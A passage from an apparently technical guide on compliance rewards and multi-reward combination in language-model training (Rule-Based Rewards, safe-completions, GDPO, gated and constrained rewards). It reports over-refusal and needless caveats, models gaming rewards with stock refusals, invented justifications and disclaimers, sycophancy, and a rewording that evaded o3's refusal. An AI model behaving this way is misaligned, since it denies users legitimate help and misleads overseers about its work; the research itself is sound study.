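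F1 gives equal weight to a percentage point of unsafe answers and a percentage point of needless refusals, so a high score does not show that a model is safer. This weighting is why the model with no safety training scored higher than the one trained on human feedback. The researchers also tested the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. By their own measure, 69% of responses contained no unsafe content after helpfulness training alone, compared with 96% with Rule-Based Rewards and 99.8% with human feedback. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards was therefore slightly less safe than the one trained on human feedback, but it avoided most of the needless refusals.

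### Training on the text of the rules

A model trained with Rule-Based Rewards is not shown the policy, so it has to infer the rules from the scores, as it would from human rankings. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method the company used to teach its o-series reasoning models the policy text itself.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of the policy in the model's prompt and collects responses whose chains of thought refer to it. A reward model with access to the policy filters out the poor responses. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining responses, so the model has to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its responses.

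In OpenAI's example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it in its chain of thought, finds a question about how to take payments that the police can't trace, applies the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. A model that had only learned to recognise requests that look forbidden could easily miss this one.

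OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get round its rules better than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was a stronger model in general than GPT-4o, one of the models in the comparison, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the policy. The imitation stage also trains the model to write reasoning that cites rules, so a reader can't tell from the reasoning whether a rule determined the answer.

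### Safe-completions

A refusal rule depends on how dangerous a request looks, which a user can change by rewording it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. The model gave full specifications when asked in technical language for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. It refused outright when the request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

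For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed what the reward measures. It had already used Rule-Based Rewards to balance helpfulness and safety in GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, and it presents the new method as a further step. One reward model scores safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

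r = h × s

The helpfulness score covers direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't assist and a safer alternative. Both reward models see only the final response, so this reward does not directly put pressure on the chain of thought. Some invented scores for a question like the one about fireworks show how the reward works:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
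|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal is safe but earns little, so training encourages the model to find something useful that it may say. The method is weakest in the middle of the safety scale, because multiplying by the safety score removes the whole reward only when that score is zero. If the safety model gave the over-detailed answer 0.7 instead of 0.5, that answer would earn 0.63, and training would favour it over the overview. The helpfulness score needs care too, because a reward model that gave high scores to whatever pleases users would encourage the kind of flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update.

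OpenAI also had to rewrite the rules. Its policy on illicit behaviour used to be based on whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but is now based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, the model may now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms, but not in usable detail. It should still refuse if a user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

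The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher on a 1-to-4 helpfulness scale. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety education or concrete alternatives scores 2 or 3, so a model trained to redirect users was bound to score higher.

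Human reviewers provide a more independent check, since they never saw OpenAI's policy. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts, mostly related to illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, same base model | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions, same base model | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

OpenAI's automatic grading showed larger safety gains for GPT-5 Thinking over o3, of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in much more than their safety rewards, so safe-completions can't explain the whole gap. In the controlled comparison on the same biological prompts, safe-completions did not change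 the safety rate but raised helpfulness by about half a point.

### Compliance training in 2026

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

OpenAI has widened its main measure of safety as its models have become more capable. For GPT-5.6, it checked that the model's output contained nothing its policies disallow. For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate that covers the model's actions as well as its words, which matters because an agent can carry out the harmful part of a task and then write a refusal. The company also reports that Astra refuses harmless requests and adds excessive or judgemental caveats less often than its predecessors.

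The rules now depend on the user. OpenAI built stricter rules for users under 18 into Astra's later training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model has also learned to refuse more when the company flags a user as potentially high-risk. The overview credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can see the results of current compliance rewards much better than the rewards themselves.

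Anthropic scores its models on adherence to Claude's written constitution and reports particularly high scores for Opus 5. Its results also show that over-refusal persists. Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests on topics in the company's usage policy, but they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the instructions its chat product gives the model, and planned to address it in training for later releases. Changing instructions is much faster than retraining, but it protects only the products that use the new instructions.

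OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, which makes scores from different releases hard to compare. To find out whether a new reward helped, a developer has to run the old and new models through the same tests.

### How models game compliance rewards

Refusal is the easiest way to exploit a compliance reward, because a nearly empty response breaks almost no rules. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions about images. They used deliberately flawed rewards to train Qwen models of four sizes to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger Qwen model then judged which responses were hacks, such as needless refusals, stock phrases and replies that ignored the question.

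Their simplest reward checked only whether the model had refused:

| Type of request | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

For ambiguous requests, refusing always earns more. When the model is unsure whether a request is risky or harmless, refusing can also earn more on average. If p is the probability that the request is risky, refusing earns an average of 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better when p exceeds one third. The reward also deducted 0.01 per word. If an answer takes 150 words and a refusal takes ten, this lowers the threshold to about 18%, although a length penalty has nothing to do with safety.

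Yao and colleagues compared this reward with two others. One added up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer and no longer favoured refusing ambiguous requests. The other also gave points for naming things visible in the image and penalised words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. The table gives the share of responses the judge classified as hacks, excluding responses to ambiguous requests.

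| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Ambiguous requests raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the refusal check from 42.6% to 48.1%. The larger models hacked less, but even the largest gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases under that reward. Training seems to have created many of the failures. Hacks were more common than average among responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's. The rates depend on one judge from the same model family, so the differences between rewards are more informative than the exact percentages.

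Models invent justifications when they are rewarded for showing the signs of a good reason. The image keywords were meant to show that the model had looked at the picture, but a model can list objects without using them. The researchers' example is a stock refusal followed by "The image contains knives." In a separate task with charts, one model supported a correct answer with visual details that weren't there. The researchers also tried using a model on this task to judge whether claims matched the image. Adding this judge to the reference-answer reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%, whereas adding keywords had raised it on the safety questions. The difference in task may explain part of the contrast.

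The researchers also tested an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for similar wording and −1 for nearly everything else. The judge classified about half of the responses from models trained on it with GRPO as hacks. This reward is unrealistic, but a grader that consistently gives higher scores to one standard apology would train the model toward the same behaviour, more slowly.

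Needless caveats have a similar cause. If a grader penalises a missing warning but not an unnecessary one, adding a warning to every response can raise the reward but never lower it. Models at Anthropic gamed an honesty reward in much the same way, by adding disclaimers.

The remedy is to penalise needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. For every rule that forbids something, training has to include similar requests that the model should answer. Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and found that changing this ratio reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The grader also has to be good enough to tell the two kinds of error apart. With small graders, their model mostly learned to refuse, and needless refusals declined as the grader got larger.

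### Fixed and learned weights for many rules

A long policy may produce dozens of scores for one response. Weighting them equally is easy to explain, but as the bank example showed, high scores on several minor rules can offset one serious violation.

Mu and colleagues compared their fitted weights with weights set by hand. The hand-set weights gave 1 to an ideal response, 1/3 to one with small faults of style, −1/3 to an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 to forbidden content. They generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted weights. Multiplying all the hand-set weights by ten made the model about as safe as the one trained on human feedback, with far fewer needless refusals. Hand-set weights can therefore work, but someone has to scale them relative to the helpfulness score, which the fitting procedure does automatically.

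Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights from the ratings alone. They had a language model score about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, then measured the entropy of each rule's scores. Entropy is high when the scores spread evenly over the whole scale and zero when they are all the same. Rules with high entropy were much worse at identifying the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. The method therefore gives rule k, with entropy H_k, the weight

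w_k = exp(−H_k/2) / (the sum of exp(−H_j/2) over all the rules)

If there were just two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 2.0, their weights would be 0.68 and 0.32. Li and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The last column covers harmless prompts that the model should answer.

| Weighting of the ten rules | All safety pairs | Harmless prompts |
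|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 65.3% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 70.4% |
| Weights learned by a small network | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Entropy-based weights | 88.5% | 72.4% |

Using several rules helped more than any refinement of their weights. On harmless prompts, every version chose the correct response less than 75% of the time, while a reward model trained on the comparisons without separate rules did so only 13.6% of the time. That low score fits the over-refusal that Mu and colleagues saw with human rankings. Li and colleagues didn't train a chat model with any of these rewards, and a reward model's benchmark rank can be a poor guide to what happens in training.

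Low entropy is also an odd reason to trust a rule. If every response gets the same score for a rule, its entropy is zero and it receives the largest possible weight, even though it can't distinguish between responses. More importantly, the method favours rules that agree with past human preferences, and annotators may overlook a breach of privacy that a company's lawyers would consider serious. For compliance, it makes more sense to fit the weights to rankings that follow from the policy, as Mu and colleagues did, with the people responsible for the rules deciding which violations are worse.

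## Combining several rewards into one training signal

A compliance policy alone can need dozens of weights, and a coding assistant's responses also get scores for test results and length. GRPO uses one advantage per response, so the training system has to combine all these scores. The combining rule determines which response gets the highest advantage when none is best on every score.

Suppose the assistant writes four responses to one request. Each response gets three scores of 1 or 0, for whether it passes the tests, stays under a length limit and complies with the company's policy.

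| Response | Tests | Brevity | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and compliant, but long | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: short and compliant, but wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: correct and short, but breaks the policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: compliant, but wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most developers would want A to win.

### Weighted sums

The commonest rule multiplies each reward r by a weight w and adds the results:

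R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

GRPO then normalises the total into an advantage, as it would a single reward. Under this rule, a gain in one reward can make up for a loss in another, and the weights determine how large the gain must be. With equal weights, A, B and C all total 2 and D totals 1.

| Weights (tests, brevity, policy) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
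| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | +1.36 | −0.73 | +0.52 | −1.15 |
| 0.5, 0.05, 0.45 | +1.70 | −0.57 | −0.32 | −0.82 |

When the rewards are added with equal weights, the update encourages a wrong answer and a policy breach as strongly as the correct, compliant response. Giving the tests twice the weight of the policy still encourages the breach. The weights in the last row discourage both B and C.

Those weights can fail on groups other than this one. If a harder request produces one response like B and three like D, no response passes the tests. The totals are then 0.50, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45, and the advantages are +1.73 for the short wrong answer and −0.58 for the others. A brevity weight of 0.0001 would give exactly the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the weight. Li and colleagues conclude in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that no fixed weight on an auxiliary reward is safe for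 a set of prompts that includes hard ones. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same cancellation in agents trained with an auxiliary reward for predictions. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range did not consistently change the size of its normalised signal.

The distortion also occurs in less extreme groups. As Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, normalising a weighted sum gives reward k an effective weight of

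w_k × σ_k / σ

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that reward within the group and σ is that of the total. If half of 16 responses pass their tests, the test reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If one of the 16 breaks the policy, the policy reward's is 0.24, so it has about half the influence of the tests at the same nominal weight. A grader whose scores all lie between 0.7 and 0.8 has less influence still.

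*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to translate English into Japanese, adding a reward for accuracy to one for readability. The readability scores varied more, which gave them more influence on training. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English. A grader preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

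*CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that when rewards rise together, their total varies more, which makes the advantages smaller. Take two pass-or-fail rewards, each earned by half the responses. If the same responses earn both, the total has a standard deviation of 1. If the rewards are independent, it is about 0.71. If every response earns exactly one of them, all the totals are equal and the model learns nothing.

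### Normalising each reward first

Per-reward normalisation does the same operations in a different order. It first calculates a separate advantage for each reward, then weights and adds the advantages:

A = w₁(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + w_K(r_K − μ_K)/σ_K

where μ_k is the group's mean for reward k. A reward on which all the responses tie contributes zero. The rule assumes that a typical difference on one reward is worth a typical difference on another, adjusted by the weights.

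With equal weights, the example works out like this:

| Response | Tests | Brevity | Policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| B | −1 | +1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1.73 | +0.27 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +0.58 | −1.42 |

The response that breaches policy now scores lower than A, because breaches are rare in the group and normalisation magnifies the penalty. But A and B still tie, because half the group passes the tests and half is brief, so normalisation gives those two rewards equal weight. Normalisation puts the rewards on a common scale, but the developer still has to specify that a correct answer matters more than a short one.

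It does preserve small weights. In the harder group, where all four responses were wrong and one was short, a brevity weight of 0.05 would give the short response an advantage of only 0.05 × 1.73 = +0.09.

In the translation experiment, Ichihara and colleagues' version of this rule raised the Llama model's accuracy score slightly, to 0.66, and its readability to 0.69. The grader preferred the trained model's translations over those of the original model 68.8% of the time.

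As with running times, dividing by a small standard deviation can magnify errors here. If one of 16 responses fails a compliance check, its policy advantage is −3.87. Such a large penalty is useful if the breach is real, but harmful if the grader has made a mistake. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the noise in GRPO's update grows as the variance of the rewards within a group shrinks.

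Correcting for unequal scales can make rankings worse. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that score a response on many criteria. It defines a criterion's reward gain as the gap between its average score when a response satisfies it and when it doesn't. Suppose a grader's politeness score averages 0.9 for polite responses and 0.1 for rude ones, while its privacy score averages 0.6 for responses that protect privacy and 0.4 for those that don't. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so at equal weights politeness has four times the influence of privacy.

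For noisy graders, capping how far any one criterion can separate two responses is safer than rescaling the scores until every gain is equal. When Fan and colleagues equalised the gains using the true labels, the share of groups that a 7-billion-parameter grader ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain had also enlarged the grader's errors on that criterion. They got better rankings with a cap.

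### GDPO

The most influential version of per-reward normalisation is NVIDIA's Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*). Liu, Dong and colleagues published it in January 2026, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that year.

Their argument concerns the information that disappears when GRPO normalises a sum. Take two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so that each response totals 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −1 and +1. They are also −1 and +1 if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better response then satisfies both rewards instead of one. GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case but −2 and +2 in the second. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which makes these figures 0.71 and 1.41.)

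The remedy first normalises each reward separately, as described above. It then takes the combined advantages of all responses to all prompts in the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The first step already centres every group on zero, so the second only divides all the advantages by one number. Without the second step, advantages would tend to grow with each added reward, and training sometimes failed to converge.

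GDPO recovers less information than Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The totals are all 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper says its advantages would differ. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* on the conference's website describes an accurate but verbose response that gets the same score as a brief but wrong one. Responses A and B are such a pair, and they still tie under GDPO.

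The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four responses to each. The format reward was either 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the reference. The results are averages over five training runs, with accuracy measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

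| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO on the sum, no division by standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO on the sum | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The gains are modest but appear on both measures and at both model sizes. Some may not come from the recovered information, because the correctness reward's range was six times as wide as the format reward's, so normalising them separately also changed their effective weights. A comparison with a sum rescaled to match those weights would have separated the two effects. Dropping the standard deviation keeps some of the lost distinctions, but the 0% result shows that it can also let the model fail completely on the smaller reward.

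The researchers used GRPO and GDPO to train three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. On the smallest model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

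On AIME 2024, the final results were as follows. The figures in brackets are the shares of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

"Untrained" means before this training. On AIME, GDPO beat the sum for all three models, by up to 6.3 percentage points, but every model solved fewer problems than before training. The Qwen model lost 6.8 points even with GDPO. This is unsurprising because the models had been using more than 4,000 tokens on most of these problems, and the length reward discouraged responses that long. Results were better on four other mathematics tests, where GDPO left accuracy below the starting level in only two of the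 twelve comparisons, both with Qwen. Across all five tests and three models, GDPO beat the sum ten times, lost four times and tied once.

Developers no longer have to implement normalisation themselves, because one setting in the training library TRL normalises the rewards before summing them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). That makes it a reasonable default when rewards have different scales, but a developer who cares about accuracy also needs to specify which reward takes priority.

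### Minimums and gates

One way to stop rewards from compensating for each other is to count only the lowest:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

Taking the minimum assumes that all the rewards are equally indispensable. This suited the steps of a mathematical argument, where one bad step ruins the result. In the coding example, each response has at least one 0, so the minimum is 0 for all four and the model learns nothing. If the model had written a correct, short and compliant response, E, instead of D, E would get +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. The minimum would therefore discourage A for being long as strongly as B for being wrong.

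A gate instead treats some rewards as conditions and the rest as extras. For the coding example, a suitable gate is

R = tests × policy × (1 + brevity)/2

A response that fails the tests or breaks the policy gets 0, whatever its length. A correct, compliant response gets 0.5 if it is long and 1 if it is short. Li and colleagues write the last factor more generally as (1 + λ × auxiliary)/(1 + λ). A larger λ gives the auxiliary reward more weight among the responses that pass.

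| Group and rule | A | B | C | D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With D, minimum | none | none | none | none |
| With D, gate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| With E, minimum | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| With E, gate | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +1.51 |

The gate is the first of these rules to encourage only A in the original group without needing carefully chosen weights. When E is available, the gate favours E over A but still encourages A. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, such a gate shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

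Gates in working systems often protect only some of the rewards. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the reward for a Cantonese reasoning model:

R = language × format × (0.5 × task + 0.5 × auxiliary)

The format score is either 0 or 1, and a response in the wrong format gets no reward. The format check also rejects reasoning blocks that contain only placeholders such as "none" or "no reasoning". The language score can be anything from 0 to 1. But correctness is only one term in a sum, so a wrong answer with perfect auxiliary scores gets 0.5, the same as a correct answer with auxiliary scores of zero. The auxiliary scores cover signs of step-by-step reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, which a model can produce without solving the problem.

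A gate can also be gradual. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with 34 components for a model that transcribes documents. A length gate reduces or removes the credit for seven content scores if the output is much longer or shorter than the reference. Overlong outputs also receive a separate penalty. Short ones don't, because an empty output could then earn a higher reward than one with half a page of correct text. The gate adds 250 characters to both lengths before comparing them, so that a small difference doesn't trigger it on a short page.

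The main drawback of a gate is that if no response in a group passes, every reward is 0 and the group provides no training signal, even about which responses broke the policy. When 10% of responses meet all the conditions, a group of four contains no passing response 66% of the time, and a group of 16 contains none 19% of the time. Errors in the conditions also accumulate. Three independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good responses will together reject 14% of them.

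Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. One version multiplied the reward by 0 if the model collided, drove off the road, went the wrong way or ran a red light. Training lowered that version's overall score on realistic scenes from 0.651 to 0.612, while a version that used adjustable constraints for most of these errors reached 0.774. They attribute the lower score to losing the training signal whenever the model made one of these errors. That may not be the whole explanation, because the starting model already avoided each error in at least 79% of those scenes.

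A developer can avoid some of the cases where a group gives no training signal by gating only brevity. In the coding example, no short response is both correct and compliant, so brevity contributes nothing. If the training system normalises the test and policy rewards separately and adds them, the advantages are +1.58 for A, −0.42 for B, −0.73 for C and −0.42 for D. A still has the highest advantage by a clear margin, and the model can still learn to comply from a group with no correct responses, though there is a risk that it learns to do so by refusing.

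### Changing the weights or adding a gate

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared these remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Then they repeated the runs with a gated length reward, which a response received only if its answer was correct. The table gives accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

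| Length reward | Weight | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Ungated | 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| Gated | 0.5 | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the models exceeded the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, less than 5% of responses were too long, compared with 85.6% before training, and accuracy stayed below its starting value of 55.4%. A short response is much easier to produce than a correct one, so the models learned to meet the length limit first at all of these weights.

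With the gate, GDPO raised accuracy above the starting level and cut overlong responses to 12.3%. With the gate in place, lower weights allowed more long responses, as expected. GRPO on the gated sum, which is the same as the gate formula for correctness and length, also beat the starting accuracy once the weight was 0.5 or less. At a weight of 0.25, GDPO was less than one point more accurate than GRPO, but it kept far more responses within the limit. Stating the priority through the gate thus seems to have improved accuracy at least as much as the change in normalisation.

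The last experiment trained the same model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. The first reward was the share of test cases passed. The second was the length reward, gated on passing every test, and some runs added a third for code that compiled and ran without errors. These are averages of the results on four sets of programming problems:

| Training | Test cases passed | Over length limit | Code with errors |
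|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two rewards, GRPO on the sum | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two rewards, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three rewards, GRPO on the sum | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three rewards, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With three rewards, the two methods passed practically the same share of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer errors. Adding the third reward clearly reduced errors, although a program that did nothing would also have earned it. With GDPO, the share of test cases passed also fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.0%.

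### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

A constraint sets a target and lets training find the weight. The developer might ask for as many passed tests as possible while at most 1% of responses break the policy. The reward becomes

R = tests − λ × breach

where breach is 1 if the response breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. After each batch, the training system adjusts the penalty λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (breach rate − target))

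The step size η determines how fast λ changes. The penalty rises while breaches exceed the target and falls once they drop below it. This rule assumes that compliance has priority until the target is met and that further improvement is then worth little or nothing.

One of the four responses in the group breaks the policy. If brevity has a separate target, such as half the responses being short, the group already meets it. The brevity penalty then stays at zero, and the advantages depend only on the policy penalty.

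| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

At λ = 1 the advantages match those of the gate, but λ takes time to reach that value. With η = 0.1 and a steady breach rate of 25%, it grows by 0.024 per step, so the answer that breaches the policy still has a positive advantage for about 28 steps. At λ = 2, a correct answer that breaches the policy scores lower than a wrong one.

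Changing λ also changes the influence of the tests, although their weight stays at 1. The formula for effective weights gives them an influence of 1 at λ = 0, 1.15 at λ = 1 and 0.71 at λ = 2. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately before applying the penalties, so that changing one penalty doesn't rescale everything else through the shared standard deviation.

The constrained method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with short reasoning as the main objective and targets for correct answers, correct format and whole-number answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7% right with an average of 257 tokens. GDPO got 76.8% with 127 tokens, and applying the same constraints to an unnormalised sum of rewards gave 73.1% with 120. The first model was much more accurate than GDPO's but used about twice as many tokens, so part of the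 difference reflects a different balance between accuracy and length.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply a constraint to average length. For a budget of B tokens, a response of length L costs

c = max((L − B)/B, 0)

and its reward is correctness minus λc. An earlier version without the floor of zero kept paying for shorter responses even when they were within budget, and the model's outputs became extremely short. The method also caps λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response that training allows. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. A correct response of 3,900 tokens then has a cost of 0.95 and still earns at least 0.05, more than a short wrong answer's 0.

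On four sets of mathematics problems, this constraint on average length cut one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while average accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. For another model, length fell from 9,940 tokens to 2,914 and accuracy from 46.7% to 44.6%. An average budget lets a model use more tokens on hard problems, which a fixed limit per response doesn't allow. But constraints on averages are a poor choice for rules that must never be broken, because a 1% target still permits a 1% breach rate.

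### Choosing a rule and setting the weights

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Write down which response should win in the awkward cases before choosing a formula. A to D are a good start. Should a wrong but honest answer beat a correct one that breaks the policy? The people responsible for the policy should help to answer that.

2. Decide what kind of demand each reward represents. Gate on conditions that nothing can compensate for, as long as their checks are reliable. Use a constraint for anything with an acceptable average rate, such as cost or length. Put preferences inside the gate with modest weights. Reserve the minimum for qualities that are worthless without each other.

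3. Score a few hundred groups of responses from the starting model. For each reward, record how often responses earn it and how much it varies within a group. Then count the groups in which no response passes the proposed gate. If there are many, use easier prompts or larger groups, give partial credit for tests that deserve it, or move a condition out of the gate.

4. Normalise the rewards separately if their spreads differ much. Cap the influence of noisy grader scores.

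5. Calculate the advantages for the recorded groups and compare them with the choices from the first step. If wrong or non-compliant responses often get positive advantages, change the rule before spending computation on training. This costs almost nothing and would have exposed the tie between A and B.

6. Try weights that are far apart, such as 1, 0.25 and 0.05, in short training runs. Small changes may do nothing, as they did for Liu, Dong and colleagues. Weights that adapt during training, such as those that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, can wait until a fixed rule has a known result to beat.

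7. Compare each result with the starting model as well as with other training methods, and continue the most promising run well past its first good result. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to write queries with an ungated length penalty. Early on, quality reached 72.8%, up from 65.5%, with a median of only six tokens of reasoning. By the end, almost no responses contained any reasoning and quality had fallen to 64.8%.

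## How sound rewards go wrong in combination

Training on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones can produce a model that gives short, wrong answers, even if each reward measures what it should. Suppose each reward is worth 1 point and a model can either reason at length about a hard problem or guess. When it reasons at length, it is right 30% of the time and never short, so it averages 0.3 points. When it guesses, it is right 10% of the time and always short, so it averages 1.1. Training therefore moves the model towards guessing, which raises its average reward but lowers its accuracy from 30% to 10%.

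A short, correct answer earns the highest total reward, 2, but the model can always write a short answer and only sometimes a correct one. The shift toward short guesses also reinforces itself, because as guesses become more common, fewer groups contain a correct response. In a group with none, the correctness reward contributes nothing to the update.

### A collapse within five steps

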